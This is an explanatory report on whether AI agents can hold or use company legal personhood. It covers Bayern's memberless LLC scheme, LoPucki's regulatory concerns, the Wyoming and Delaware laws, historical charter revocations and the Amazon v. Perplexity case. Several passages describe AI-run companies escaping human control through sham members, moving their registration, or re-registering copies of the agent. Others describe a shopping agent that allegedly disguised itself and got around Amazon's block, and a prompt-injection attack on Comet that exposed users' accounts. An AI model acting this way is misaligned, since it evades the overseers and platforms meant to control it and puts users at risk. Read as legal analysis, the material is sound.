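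Like Argentina's bill, this is a test of letting an agent use a company's legal personhood without holding any itself. Argentina's Congress has to vote first, but if Bayern is right, an American founder with a good lawyer could create the company without new legislation.

### How a founder could leave a company to an AI agent

Bayern's method uses a limited liability company (LLC), an American type of company whose owners, called members, write most of its internal rules themselves in an operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps. Suppose the founder of the café's wholesaler follows them:

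1. She forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has the company adopt an operating agreement that commits it to whatever the AI agent decides.
3. She transfers the agent's hardware to the company, along with any intellectual property rights in the agent.
4. She gives up her membership, which leaves the company with no members.

The company would keep its warehouse, stock and debts, and the operating agreement would make each of the agent's decisions a decision of the company. Bayern thinks even a simple program that brokers online storage could run such a company, as long as it had some way to respond to lawsuits, since a defendant that never answers usually loses. The founder could hire a lawyer to handle lawsuits before she left.

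The first three steps are fairly ordinary. The fourth depends on how state law treats an LLC that has lost its last member, and states differ. Many base their LLC statutes on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law.

| Law | Rule for an LLC without members, as Bayern reads it |
|---|---|
| Revised Uniform Act, section 701(a)(3) | The company dissolves after 90 days, unless its operating agreement provides otherwise |
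| New York, section 701(a)(4) | The company dissolves, with exceptions that give it a limited time to find a new member |
| Virginia | A company can start without members, and has no default deadline for replacing the last one who leaves |

Bayern's reading of the model law relies on section 105(c), which lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change. The 90-day rule is not on the list, so the wholesaler's founder could extend the period to 90 years.

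### Whether a court would accept it

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written several replies to Bayern, thinks courts would not let the company continue. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so in his view a company without members is no longer an LLC. He also points out that the statute refers to a manager as "him or her", which suggests a human. His broader objection is that judges avoid reading statutes in ways that produce absurd results.

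Bayern answers that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that a later section expressly covers companies with no members. Companies have managed other companies in New York for decades, regardless of which pronoun the statute uses. Several states also let lawyers set up "shelf" companies, which have no members until somebody needs the company. Even if a court found that the company had dissolved, the company would still exist while it settled its affairs, possibly for years.

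These replies show that the statutes allow a company to have no members for a time, but they are weaker evidence that legislators meant to let one trade indefinitely. A shelf company lacks members only until it gets an owner, and Bayern accepts that it differs from a company run by software. A dissolved company can collect debts and defend lawsuits, but it is supposed to be closing, so the agent would gain little more than time.

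Bayern also argues that a court would probably not face the question until the company had been trading for a while. In his example, an LLC controlled by a robot buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC. It is hard to see what legal wrong the neighbours have suffered, or why the seller should get the house back. This is a good argument for leaving the sale alone, but a court could let the sale stand and still order the company to close.

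Watson (2021) argues in *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History* that control of companies by AI is less radical than it looks. In her view, companies have been separate from human beings since the seventeenth century, when the directors of the English East India Company had to start acting for the shareholders' capital instead of the shareholders themselves. However, those directors were still people, and a court could question or punish them.

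Bayern cites no court that has ruled on a company of this kind, so the fourth step remains untested.

### Members who cannot interfere

A founder who doubted the fourth step could give the company members with no real power. Bayern suggests forming two LLCs, making each a member of the other, and then leaving both. Each company would then have a member, as the law may require, but that member would be the other company and not a human.

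The founder could also recruit 1,000 strangers as members, pay each a small sum, and write an operating agreement under which any change needs 990 votes. If she paid 20 of them to vote against everything, no proposal could get more than 980. She could even register a false member illegally, and an outsider would have trouble finding out because operating agreements are private.

A rule that every company must have a member would therefore do little to keep a human in charge, because none of the 1,000 strangers would have the power to overrule the agent. A legislature would have to require a person with that power.

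### Whether such a company exists

Nobody appears to have documented a company that an AI system controls without any human owner or manager. The closest claim comes from ClawBank, which builds financial services for AI agents. According to JBizNews, ClawBank announced on 1 May 2026 that its agent Manfred had formed a company in Ohio, Aineko LLC, without direct instruction, and had obtained a tax number for it. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* quotes the developers as saying that, to their knowledge, no agent had done this before.

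Both reports rely on the developers' account. Even if that account is accurate, filing the papers for a company is different from controlling it with no human members, and ClawBank's announcement does not establish such control. The federal tax authority requires applicants for a company's federal tax number to name an individual responsible for the company.

Other projects keep a person involved. *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* (Crawford, 2026) promotes a service from the financial company Meow in which an agent guides its human operator through forming an LLC and opening a bank account in one conversation. *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (Brooklyn Law School, 2025) describes a legal clinic that studied whether an AI system could be the managing member of a Wyoming company but did not register such a company.

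The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none exists, because a founder who used Bayern's method would not have to tell anyone.

### LoPucki's argument

Bayern accepts that legislatures could repeal the statutes he relies on, and that a state could regulate, sue or dissolve a company that software controls. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, doubts that these measures would be effective. He expects these companies to be most successful in crime, because software is harder to catch than a person and impossible to punish. Registering a company would give the software an identity it could use to do business without revealing that it was software.

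LoPucki gives four reasons why governments would struggle to respond. Software can lawfully control most types of company in most countries, so closing the gap in LLC law would leave many others open. A company can move its registration quickly. Governments, particularly in the United States, often don't know who controls the companies they register. American states compete for registration fees, so a state that imposes a restriction may lose registrations to other states. He concludes that it is "virtually impossible for any government to regulate algorithmic control of entities".

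Suppose the wholesaler's state passes a law requiring every company to have a human manager from January, and in December the agent moves the registration to a state with no such law. The café still gets its beans from the same warehouse, but the first state has lost the annual fee. It has also lost its authority over how the company governs itself, because American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company is registered to its internal affairs. Bayern relies on this rule when he argues that his method needs only one willing state.

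LoPucki's conclusion holds only under certain conditions, and governments could change each of them.

| What must be true | What would defeat it |
|---|---|
| At least one state or country keeps registering these companies | National legislation, or an international agreement that includes the main registries |
| Other places let them do business | A rule that companies from elsewhere must name a responsible human |
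| A company can leave before a restriction applies to it | A ban on moving while a case is pending, or assets that cannot move |
| Officials cannot tell who controls a company | Identity checks on owners and managers, with penalties for false names |

The first condition is the hardest to change, because a single small country could keep its registry open. The other conditions matter more for a business with a warehouse and local customers than for one that sells online storage for cryptocurrency. If a judge dissolved a company, officials could lock its warehouse, but they might be unable to reach money that its agent held in a digital wallet.

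### Wyoming's DAO law

Wyoming's experience suggests that states do not always compete by removing restrictions. Reyes, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, dates the state's law on decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) to July 2021. The legislature's original *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* let an LLC register as "algorithmically managed", meaning that it was managed by a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically. The company needed at least one member when it formed, but the supplement had no rule of its own for a DAO whose members all later left.

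The legislature tightened the law within a year. Its 2022 bill, *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments*, proposed that a DAO's founding documents explain how its members would manage it and how much they would leave to software. The amendments took effect on 9 March 2022, according to the Wyoming Secretary of State's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO)* (2022). Under the current text of Wyoming Statutes' *§ 17-31-114*, a DAO dissolves if:

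- the period fixed for its existence ends;
- a majority of its members vote to dissolve it;
- an event occurs that its own rules name as a ground;
- it approves no proposals and takes no action for a year;
- it no longer has a lawful purpose, or no longer has at least one human being in control;
- all its members withdraw.

As introduced, the 2022 bill would also have let any interested party ask a court to dissolve a DAO on these grounds. That would matter for a company without members, since nobody inside it would have a reason to complain.

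A country that wanted to end Bayern's companies would need something close to Wyoming's requirement for human control, which the state adopted about eight months after its first DAO law. But the requirement applies only to companies that choose to register as DAOs. The 2021 supplement left the rules for ordinary LLCs unchanged, so a founder could avoid the requirement by leaving "DAO" out of the company's name and papers.

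Other laws vary in how many people they require. A Vermont statute that Bayern cites lets an LLC provide for its governance "in whole or in part" through blockchain technology. According to Reyes, Tennessee confirmed in 2022 that organisations run solely by smart contracts could form a recognised business entity. The Marshall Islands passed its own DAO law the same year. Wyoming added a legal form for nonprofit groups in 2024, but under the Wyoming Statutes (2024), a group with fewer than 100 members normally becomes an ordinary nonprofit association.

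No official count of the companies registered under these laws is readily available, so it is difficult to judge how many companies Wyoming affected when it tightened its rules, or how much business it risked. If only a few DAOs were registered there, the state risked very little by restricting them.

### Delaware's proposal

Delaware has far more to gain from a new type of company. According to Spotlight Delaware, more than two million companies have their legal home there, and their taxes and fees bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. In June 2026 a state committee proposed a new form, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), which an AI agent would manage. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez told the committee that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Legislators are likely to introduce the bill to create AICs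 in 2027.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, make an argument that resembles LoPucki's but leads to the opposite policy. They write that if the United States offers no accountable home for companies run by AI, the companies' activity will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. They conclude that Delaware should register and supervise these companies. John Nay also co-wrote *The Phantom Agent* and founded Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the plan. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the proposal was written by the official who would run the scheme and the founder of a firm that helped design it.

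The draft is nevertheless stricter than ordinary LLC law. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), each AIC must have exactly one member, who must keep enough money in the company, and creditors can enforce that duty. One AIC cannot be a member of another, which rules out Bayern's pair of companies that own each other. If the company loses its agent, the member has 30 days to appoint a new one and must run the business until it takes over.

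The draft also sets out how each experiment could end. Applicants would have to swear that they can shut the agent down, and explain who would take over its obligations to customers. The Secretary of State could suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC dissolved, on grounds as broad as harm to the interests of Delaware's residents. The participant could appeal to the supervising committee but could not challenge the committee's decision in court. Each experiment could last up to 24 months, and the programme would end after 30 months unless legislators extended it.

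The draft doesn't require an AIC to have a human owner. The AIC's single member can be another Delaware company, including an LLC, so a company without human members might apply to own one. That company would have to name a human contact, and the committee could reject its application.

Delaware's plan supports LoPucki's claim that states compete, but not his prediction that competition leads to no meaningful regulation. That prediction would face a harder test after the trial, because Patibanda-Sanchez wants to move the AIC into permanent law if the trial succeeds. If 100,000 of these companies then paid $300 a year each, the state would receive $30 million annually, and a legislator who wanted to abolish them would have to replace that revenue. Giving every agent its own LLC, as Crawford recommends, would make it easy to reach 100,000 companies.

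### Refusing companies from elsewhere

A state can bar a company registered in Delaware, or anywhere else, from doing business within its borders unless a human being answers for it. Wyoming already has a blunter rule. Wyoming Statutes *§ 17-31-116* forbids the Secretary of State to issue a certificate of authority to any DAO from outside the state. Companies formed elsewhere need this certificate to do business in an American state. Those that do business without one usually cannot sue there, though their contracts generally remain valid.

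A DAO formed elsewhere might get around Wyoming's rule by calling itself an ordinary LLC. A more effective rule would require every outside company to name a person who can overrule its software and who accepts liability if it does harm. Most companies could comply easily because they already have directors. An AI-run company could pay somebody just to be named, but that person would charge more if the risk of having to compensate victims were higher. The federal constitution limits how far one state can restrict trade from another, so the rule would be more likely to survive a court challenge if Congress adopted it. Other countries could apply it to American companies without waiting for Congress.

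It would be harder to refuse these companies once local businesses relied on them. The rule would also need to protect people who had already dealt with one, because if the law stopped recognising the wholesaler altogether, the café owner might have nobody to sue over a missing delivery.

Reyes suggests that companies with almost no human involvement might receive only "limited personhood", meaning that people could sue them and they could buy insurance, but they would have no other rights. The café owner could then claim against the wholesaler and its insurer. The wholesaler could not sue her for an unpaid bill, which would give it a good reason to find a human member.

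## How states have taken back the legal status of companies

For over two centuries, states have created companies as artificial legal persons and later wanted to change or abolish some of them. This experience is the closest tested precedent for taking legal personhood back from AI agents. In the United States, the main rule came from a dispute over Dartmouth College.

### New Hampshire and Dartmouth College

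In 1769 George III granted a charter to the twelve trustees of Dartmouth College, who would choose their own successors for ever. Private donors funded the college, which grew out of a charity school for Native American children that a minister, Eleazar Wheelock, had set up at his own expense. Wheelock left the presidency to his son John. O'Kelley (2021) recounts in *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About?* how John fell out with the trustees, who removed him in 1815. His efforts to get the post back led the state legislature to change the charter in June 1816.

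The new law turned the college into a university and raised the number of trustees to 21, with the governor and his council appointing the nine new ones. It also created a board of 25 overseers who could inspect and block the trustees' most important decisions. The old trustees refused to accept the law, and for a time two institutions, each with its own students and teachers, claimed to be the real Dartmouth. The old trustees sued William Woodward, who held the college's records, seal and account books under the new law, but they lost in the state court.

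The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), with one justice dissenting. The federal constitution forbids states to pass any "law impairing the obligation of contracts". Chief Justice John Marshall held that the charter was a contract between the donors, the trustees and the Crown, and that New Hampshire had inherited the Crown's obligations at the Revolution. People had given property to the college in reliance on the charter's terms, which limited the board to twelve trustees. The state had broken those terms by giving control to the governor's appointees. The court declared the new laws void and awarded the trustees $20,000.

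The state's side had argued that the college was a public institution because it served the public and existed because of a government charter. Marshall replied that a private teacher does not become a public officer by teaching. He said incorporation only let a changing group of people hold property as if they were one person, and gave the government no new power over the institution.

Marshall found it harder to answer another objection, that it was unclear whose contract the state had broken. The donors had given their money away, the students came and went, and the trustees had no personal stake in the property. He answered that the corporation stood in the donors' place and could defend their wishes after their deaths. He admitted that the framers of the Constitution had probably not thought of such a case, but held that their words covered it.

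The ruling could matter for AI agents. Suppose a state made them legal persons, and a donor gave one of them $5 million to run a free library permanently. Ten years later, the legislature requires every such agent to have a board of human overseers, much as New Hampshire tried to do with Dartmouth. The library could argue that the donor gave the money in reliance on the original terms. The rule binds only American states, however. Marshall accepted that the British Parliament could have annulled the charter, even if everyone would have called it a breach of faith.

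### The reserved power

Justice Joseph Story agreed with Marshall, but his opinion also showed legislatures how to avoid the same result. If they wanted authority to change a charter, he wrote, it "must be reserved in the grant". Story took the idea from an earlier Massachusetts decision. Dartmouth's charter contained no such reservation.

According to Bloomberg Government's *Dark Money Critics Wield Corporate Law Against Citizens United*, every state then passed laws or constitutional amendments to make clear that it could change its chartering statutes at will, and all of them are effectively still in force. Delaware's clause, in the Delaware Code's *Reserved power of State to amend or repeal chapter* (2019), remained in the code in January 2026. It begins, "This chapter may be amended or repealed, at the pleasure of the General Assembly". The clause also makes the state's corporation law,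 with all later amendments, part of every company's charter, so anyone who founds a corporation in Delaware agrees in advance to future changes in that law.

The historian Leonard Levy notes in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* that the Supreme Court has never overruled its doctrine that a charter is a contract. When a state reserves the power to change or repeal a charter, that power becomes a term of the contract.

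Delaware's clause does not let a repeal take away a remedy against a company or its officers for a liability they have already incurred. If the café's wholesaler were a Delaware corporation and owed the café owner for spoiled beans, she would keep her claim even after a repeal.

In 1967 Delaware repealed its whole corporation chapter and replaced it with a new one, with two-thirds of the members of each house in favour, according to the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Chapter 1 of Title 8*. Existing companies continued under the new chapter. A legislature can therefore rewrite the rules for a whole class of legal persons at once, but Delaware did not try to abolish their legal status.

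A state that gave AI agents legal personhood could easily include a similar clause, which would defeat the library's argument about broken promises. The legislature would still have to decide who took over the library's money and find somebody to run the library.

### The ends of the East India companies

The Dutch East India Company, which Milei credited with giving the world limited liability, was close to ruin before the state abolished it. Founded in 1602, it operated under a charter that expired unless the government renewed it, much as some designers want an AI agent's authority to expire. The company lost ships and trade in a war with Britain from 1780 to 1784 and borrowed heavily to survive. Revolutionaries with French support founded the Batavian Republic in 1795. Its government replaced the company's directors with a state committee in 1796 and let the charter lapse at the end of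 1799. The state took over the company's territories and its debts, which exceeded 100 million guilders.

The British East India Company lost its powers over the course of a century. World History Encyclopedia's *Fall of the East India Company* attributes Parliament's repeated restrictions on the company to allegations of corruption and unaccountability, and its loss of independence to the Indian rebellion of 1857–58.

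| Year | What Parliament did | What the company still had |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Increased state control after the company needed a £1.4 million loan | Its trade and its territories |
| 1813 | Ended its monopoly of trade with India | Its monopoly of trade with China, and the government of its territories |
| 1833 | Ended its trading business | The government of its territories, and a guaranteed dividend |
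| 1858 | Moved the government of India to the Crown | The dividend and its legal existence |
| 1874 | Bought out the dividend and dissolved the company | Nothing |

The East India Company's shareholders did well under the 1833 settlement. They received 10.5% a year on £6 million of stock, or £630,000, and Parliament could buy them out from April 1874 at twice the stock's face value, £12 million in all. The 1858 Act charged both the dividend and the company's debts to the revenues of India, so Indian taxpayers paid for them.

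The company had also been holding its territories in trust for the Crown only "until Parliament should otherwise provide", according to UK Parliament's *An Act for the better Government of India* of 1858. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that in March 1873 the House of Commons ordered its Speaker to give the company notice that Parliament would redeem the dividend thirteen months later. UK Parliament's *East India Stock Dividend Redemption Act 1873* let the government offer shareholders other securities in place of the dividend and specified who could accept for a child who had inherited stock.

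The law therefore did little to restrain Parliament. A more likely reason for the delay is that Britain relied on the company to govern India. When the Crown took over in 1858, it also took over the company's soldiers and officials, so their work continued under a new employer. A government could likewise end the legal personhood of AI agents and keep them at work, which would solve the legal problem but would not reduce dependence on them.

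### Closing one company or abolishing them all

A single company is much easier to end. In most American states its owners can vote to dissolve it, and the state registry can dissolve it for failing to file reports or pay fees. The attorney general can also ask a court to dissolve a company that obtained its charter by fraud or abused its powers. The idea behind this last procedure predates the Dartmouth case. A note to the Supreme Court opinions quotes an earlier ruling that a private corporation can forfeit its rights through misuse or neglect, but only by a court's decision.

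After dissolution, a company stops taking new business, collects what it is owed, pays its creditors and gives anything left to its owners. Registries have long closed companies in batches. A notice from about 1887 in The Gazette, Britain's official journal, lists companies that the registrar had dissolved that day by striking them off the register.

These procedures work partly because other companies remain. If a court dissolves the café's wholesaler, the liquidator can sell its vans to a competitor, and the café can buy its beans there. If a state abolished all companies, the liquidator would have no competitor to sell the vans to. The state would also have to settle each company's affairs separately. A thousand liquidators who each closed fifty companies a year would need forty years to close Delaware's two million.

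A legislature could avoid the queue by transferring every company's property and debts to its owners overnight. But someone with a few shares in an airline would then be liable for its debts. Owners would also have a strong claim to compensation, unlike the owners of a company that a court closes for fraud. The federal constitution requires a state to pay for private property it takes, and most owners affected by the transfer would have done nothing wrong.

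The same difference would apply to automated companies. A state with fifty of them could settle each one's affairs separately, but a state with 100,000 would probably do better to let the companies continue to exist and change what they may do, for example by requiring a human manager from a certain date.

### Constitutional rights and Montana's new law

In the 1880s, the US Supreme Court began to treat companies as persons under the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees due process and equal protection. Companies' constitutional rights grew from then on, and an ordinary vote cannot repeal them.

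Judges still quote the Dartmouth case when they argue about these rights. In that case, Marshall called a corporation "an artificial being" with only the properties its charter gives it, either expressly or as incidental to its existence. O'Kelley notes that dissenting justices quoted him in *Bellotti* (1978), on company spending in ballot campaigns, and in *Citizens United* (2010), on company spending in elections. The companies' side won both cases. O'Kelley reads Marshall's whole opinion as closer to the winning side, because he thinks it presumes that a corporation has the same constitutional rights as a human being unless there is clear evidence to the contrary.

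In 1912, after years of domination by copper magnates, Montana banned companies from spending money to influence elections. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2012 on the basis of *Citizens United*, according to Thomas (2026), in *Montana Passes Trio of Ballot Issues*. Montana had not given companies any new right in the meantime, and the century-old ban became unlawful because of a case about a federal statute.

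In November 2026, about 65% of Montana's voters approved another attempt, Initiative 194, which relies on the reserved power. It removes political spending from the powers that the state grants to companies, instead of prohibiting companies from using a right. The text, in the Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)*, describes legal status as a conditional grant that the state may "define, limit, revise, or withdraw". The initiative also covers companies from elsewhere that do business in Montana, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

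Under Montana law, a company that breaks the rule loses limited liability and its other privileges. To get them back, it must at least give up all the money involved and certify that it will comply in future. Contracts and debts from before the law took effect remain valid.

The campaign's original plan was more drastic. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025), that draft would have revoked all companies' powers and then granted back those they needed for business. Montana's highest court rejected it because it combined changes on which voters were entitled to vote separately, Missoula Current reported. A voter might want to stop companies from spending on elections without revoking their other powers.

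The new law's survival is far from certain. The law firm Holtzman Vogel says in *Montana Adopts Ballot Initiative to Ban Corporate Election Spending* that it clearly conflicts with *Citizens United* and *Bellotti*. Bradley Smith, a former chairman of the Federal Election Commission, objects that a state cannot get around free speech protections by calling speech a corporate power instead of a right, according to UA.News' *Montana votes on limits to corporate political spending*. Tom Moore, who developed the legal theory, answers that the state is changing the powers it grants rather than regulating an existing right.

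Hawaii passed a similar law in May 2026 and already faces two federal lawsuits, one from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Such lawsuits may take years, even if the state wins. The state attorney general's office had opposed the bill, partly because it would be difficult and costly to defend, as Hawaiʻi Public Radio reported in *Gov. Green signs law that targets corporate influence in politics* (2026).

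Bloomberg Government also reports a warning that a ruling against Montana would cast doubt on every state's reserved power. That warning may go too far, because a court could bar states from using this power to restrict political speech but still let them change companies' other powers or stop offering a type of company.

If companies run by AI agents had the same speech rights as other companies, a legislature might be unable to stop them from spending money to prevent a vote to repeal their legal status.

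### People who can be jailed, and agents that can be copied

Marshall thought corporations existed mainly for "clothing bodies of men, in succession" with the ability to act as one. A judge who dissolves a company can order its directors to hand over the books and bank accounts, and jail them for contempt if they refuse. An AI agent cannot go to prison, as Harari pointed out in his reply to Milei. The comparison with companies holds fairly well where an agent has a human principal, because the judge can give the order to that person. It is much weaker for Bayern's companies, which have no human in charge.

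Striking a company off the register ends it, because a company exists only in law. An AI agent struck off the register would keep running as software, and its operator could copy it and register the copies as new companies the same day.

Some human directors leave a company's debts behind and start another under a new name. British courts can ban such a person from running companies for up to 15 years, and the ban works because a person has one body and a date of birth. To ban an agent, a court would have to recognise its copies, including modified or renamed ones.

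When Parliament replaced the East India Company with the Crown, the Company's officials had good reason to work for the new employer because they wanted their salaries and pensions. Copies of an AI agent run for whoever controls the computers. If that is a firm abroad, the agents could go on trading as before even after a legislature repealed their legal personhood.

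## Amazon against Perplexity: whether a user's agent may enter a website

An AI agent that shops or books travel for a user has to use other companies' websites, and those companies may not want it there. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI startup, in a federal court in California over an agent that shopped on Amazon for Perplexity's users. The case is about whether the agent may act on Amazon's site, and neither company claims that the agent is a legal person.

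### What the agent did

The agent, called the Assistant, is an optional part of Comet, a web browser that Perplexity released in 2025. Suppose the café owner asks it to buy 2,000 paper cups. Comet runs on her own computer and opens Amazon's website, where she is logged in. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Judge Milan Smith describes this process in the appeals court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026).

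Amazon cannot easily tell whether the café owner or her agent is shopping. A browser sends websites a "user-agent string", a line of text that normally names the browser. Amazon alleges that Comet identified itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026).

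Amazon's lawyer gave the company's account of the dispute in a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025). In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself, which could have made returns difficult. It agreed to stop, and to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies reached terms. In August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet's agent, asked Perplexity to identify it, and blocked it when Perplexity refused. Kaba wrote that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string to get around it.

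### Facebook v. Power Ventures and the first ruling

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law from 1984, and a similar California statute. To win under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorization, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Amazon called the alleged access a trespass that used "code rather than a lockpick" in its complaint, which is quoted in MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025).

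The café owner had given the agent permission to use her account, but Amazon had refused it access. The closest precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, decided in 2016 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Power Ventures let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. It ran a promotion that rewarded users for inviting others to join and triggered messages to their friends on Facebook. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter. The court held that Power had broken the hacking law by continuing to access Facebook after the letter, even though its users had agreed to share the promotion.

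On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney relied on that case to grant Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the lawsuit continues. No court had applied the precedent to AI agents before, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Chesney had earlier indicated that the decision was close, but she found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, an agent needs consent from both the user and the site, and the site can withdraw its consent by letter.

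Search Engine Journal reported that the order would have barred Perplexity from using Comet or any other AI agent in the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems, and required it to destroy the Amazon data it had collected through Comet. Perplexity asked the judge to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond to cover Perplexity's losses if the injunction turned out to be wrong. She refused because she had too little information to estimate those losses, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*.

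The Ninth Circuit paused the ban just before it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). Comet's users could keep shopping on Amazon during the appeal.

### The appeals court's answer

On 4 August 2026 three judges lifted the injunction. It was the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users may access online platforms, according to *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* in The Indian Express. The judges decided the case on the word "access". The federal law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the judges regarded the Assistant as a tool. They then had to decide whether the user or Perplexity was accessing Amazon's computers.

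They concluded that the user, rather than Perplexity, had entered Amazon's servers, because only her browser communicated with them. Perplexity did not enter the servers merely by receiving screenshots and returning instructions. Contract law similarly attributes an agent's order to the person using it.

| | Power Ventures (2016) | Perplexity (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the service did | Caused promotional messages to go to users' friends | Shopped for users who asked it to |
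| The site's objection | Cease-and-desist letter and blocks | Cease-and-desist letter and a block |
| Who accessed the site | The court assumed it was Power | The user |
| Whether the site's refusal made access unlawful | Yes, after the letter | Not decided |
| Result | Power was liable | The court lifted the injunction |

The August ruling therefore doesn't overturn *Power Ventures*. Smith pointed out that the earlier court had assumed access without discussing it and had mostly analyzed authorization. Because he found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, he did not have to decide whose permission counts.

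The judges also considered what Amazon's reading would mean for users. If Perplexity committed a crime each time the Assistant opened an Amazon page, the café owner might have helped it commit one by asking for paper cups. The court thought Congress was unlikely to have intended this. The hacking law is also mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve real ambiguities in it in favour of the accused.

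The court left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself would be entering Amazon's servers. It also did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other kinds of law. In a footnote, it added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

That footnote matters for the café owner because she agreed to those terms when she opened her account. If they forbid the agent, she may be breaking her contract by using it, and Amazon could presumably close her account. In contract law, then, Amazon's refusal can outweigh her permission, but she would not face a criminal charge.

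### The lawsuit since August

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law than on hacking law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The accusation could matter a great deal if Amazon proves it, because the August ruling depended on a particular description of how Comet works.

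Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The argument that only users entered the site would be much weaker if employees had entered it themselves.

On 1 December a judge removed parts of the lawsuit but let Amazon pursue its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). The judge decided only that those claims are strong enough to continue. More than a year after Amazon sued, no court has finally decided whether Perplexity broke the law.

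### Security and the choice of a helper

Amazon has good reasons to want to know when an agent is using a customer's account. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI model reads. Nobody has a complete defence against it. A dishonest seller could, for example, hide an instruction in a product photo telling shopping agents to choose that product. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* describes how Brave, which makes a rival browser, demonstrated an attack on Comet. A user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page containing hidden instructions, and the attacker gained access to the user's Perplexity account and email.

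The blog's author, who used to work at Firefox's maker, Mozilla, takes the risk seriously but doubts that it is why Amazon sued. Every browser has security flaws, and some of them let an attacker do just as much damage. The appeals court also found Amazon's evidence thin, since only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon's.

Amazon also objects to the quality of the agent's shopping. In his letter, Kaba complained that the agent may not choose the best price or delivery method, and that it doesn't offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way. The court considered this harm rather abstract. Customers had chosen to use the agent, so it was unclear how far they would blame even the agent for worse shopping, let alone Amazon.

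Perplexity argues that Amazon is really protecting its advertising, since the agent has no "eyeballs" to see the adverts. Amazon made about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. Sellers pay to appear near the top of its search results, and an agent looking for the cheapest cups can ignore those paid listings. The former Mozilla employee argues that a browser should serve its user, as it does when it blocks adverts or translates a page. On that view, the café owner may choose a shopping agent for the same reason she chooses a browser.

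He also offers an innocent explanation for a browser that calls itself Chrome. Websites often disable features for browsers they don't recognise, so the makers of new browsers copy the names of established ones. The text Chrome sends to identify itself includes the names of competing browsers for this reason. But this practice would not explain releasing a new version to get around a block, if Perplexity did that.

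An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison works well for the accounts that Perplexity managed in 2024, when it stood between Amazon and the customer. It works less well for Comet, because the café owner has her own account and pays Amazon directly. Using Comet is closer to sending a friend to collect her dinner, which a restaurant may still allow even if it refuses delivery apps.

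If Comet identified its agent, Amazon could watch for attacks and sort out mistaken orders more easily. But Amazon could also refuse the agent, which gives Perplexity a reason to keep the agent hidden. A compromise would need a rule about when a site may refuse an agent that identifies itself, and neither the hacking law nor Amazon's terms provide one that protects the user's choice.

Users also cannot assume that their chosen agent serves their interests. Comet users have brought a class action claiming that the browser sends Perplexity the full address of every page they visit, even if they never open the Assistant and have turned off access to their browsing history. Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* reports that these addresses can contain search terms or account numbers. The claims are unproven, but they lend some support to Amazon's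 privacy concerns.

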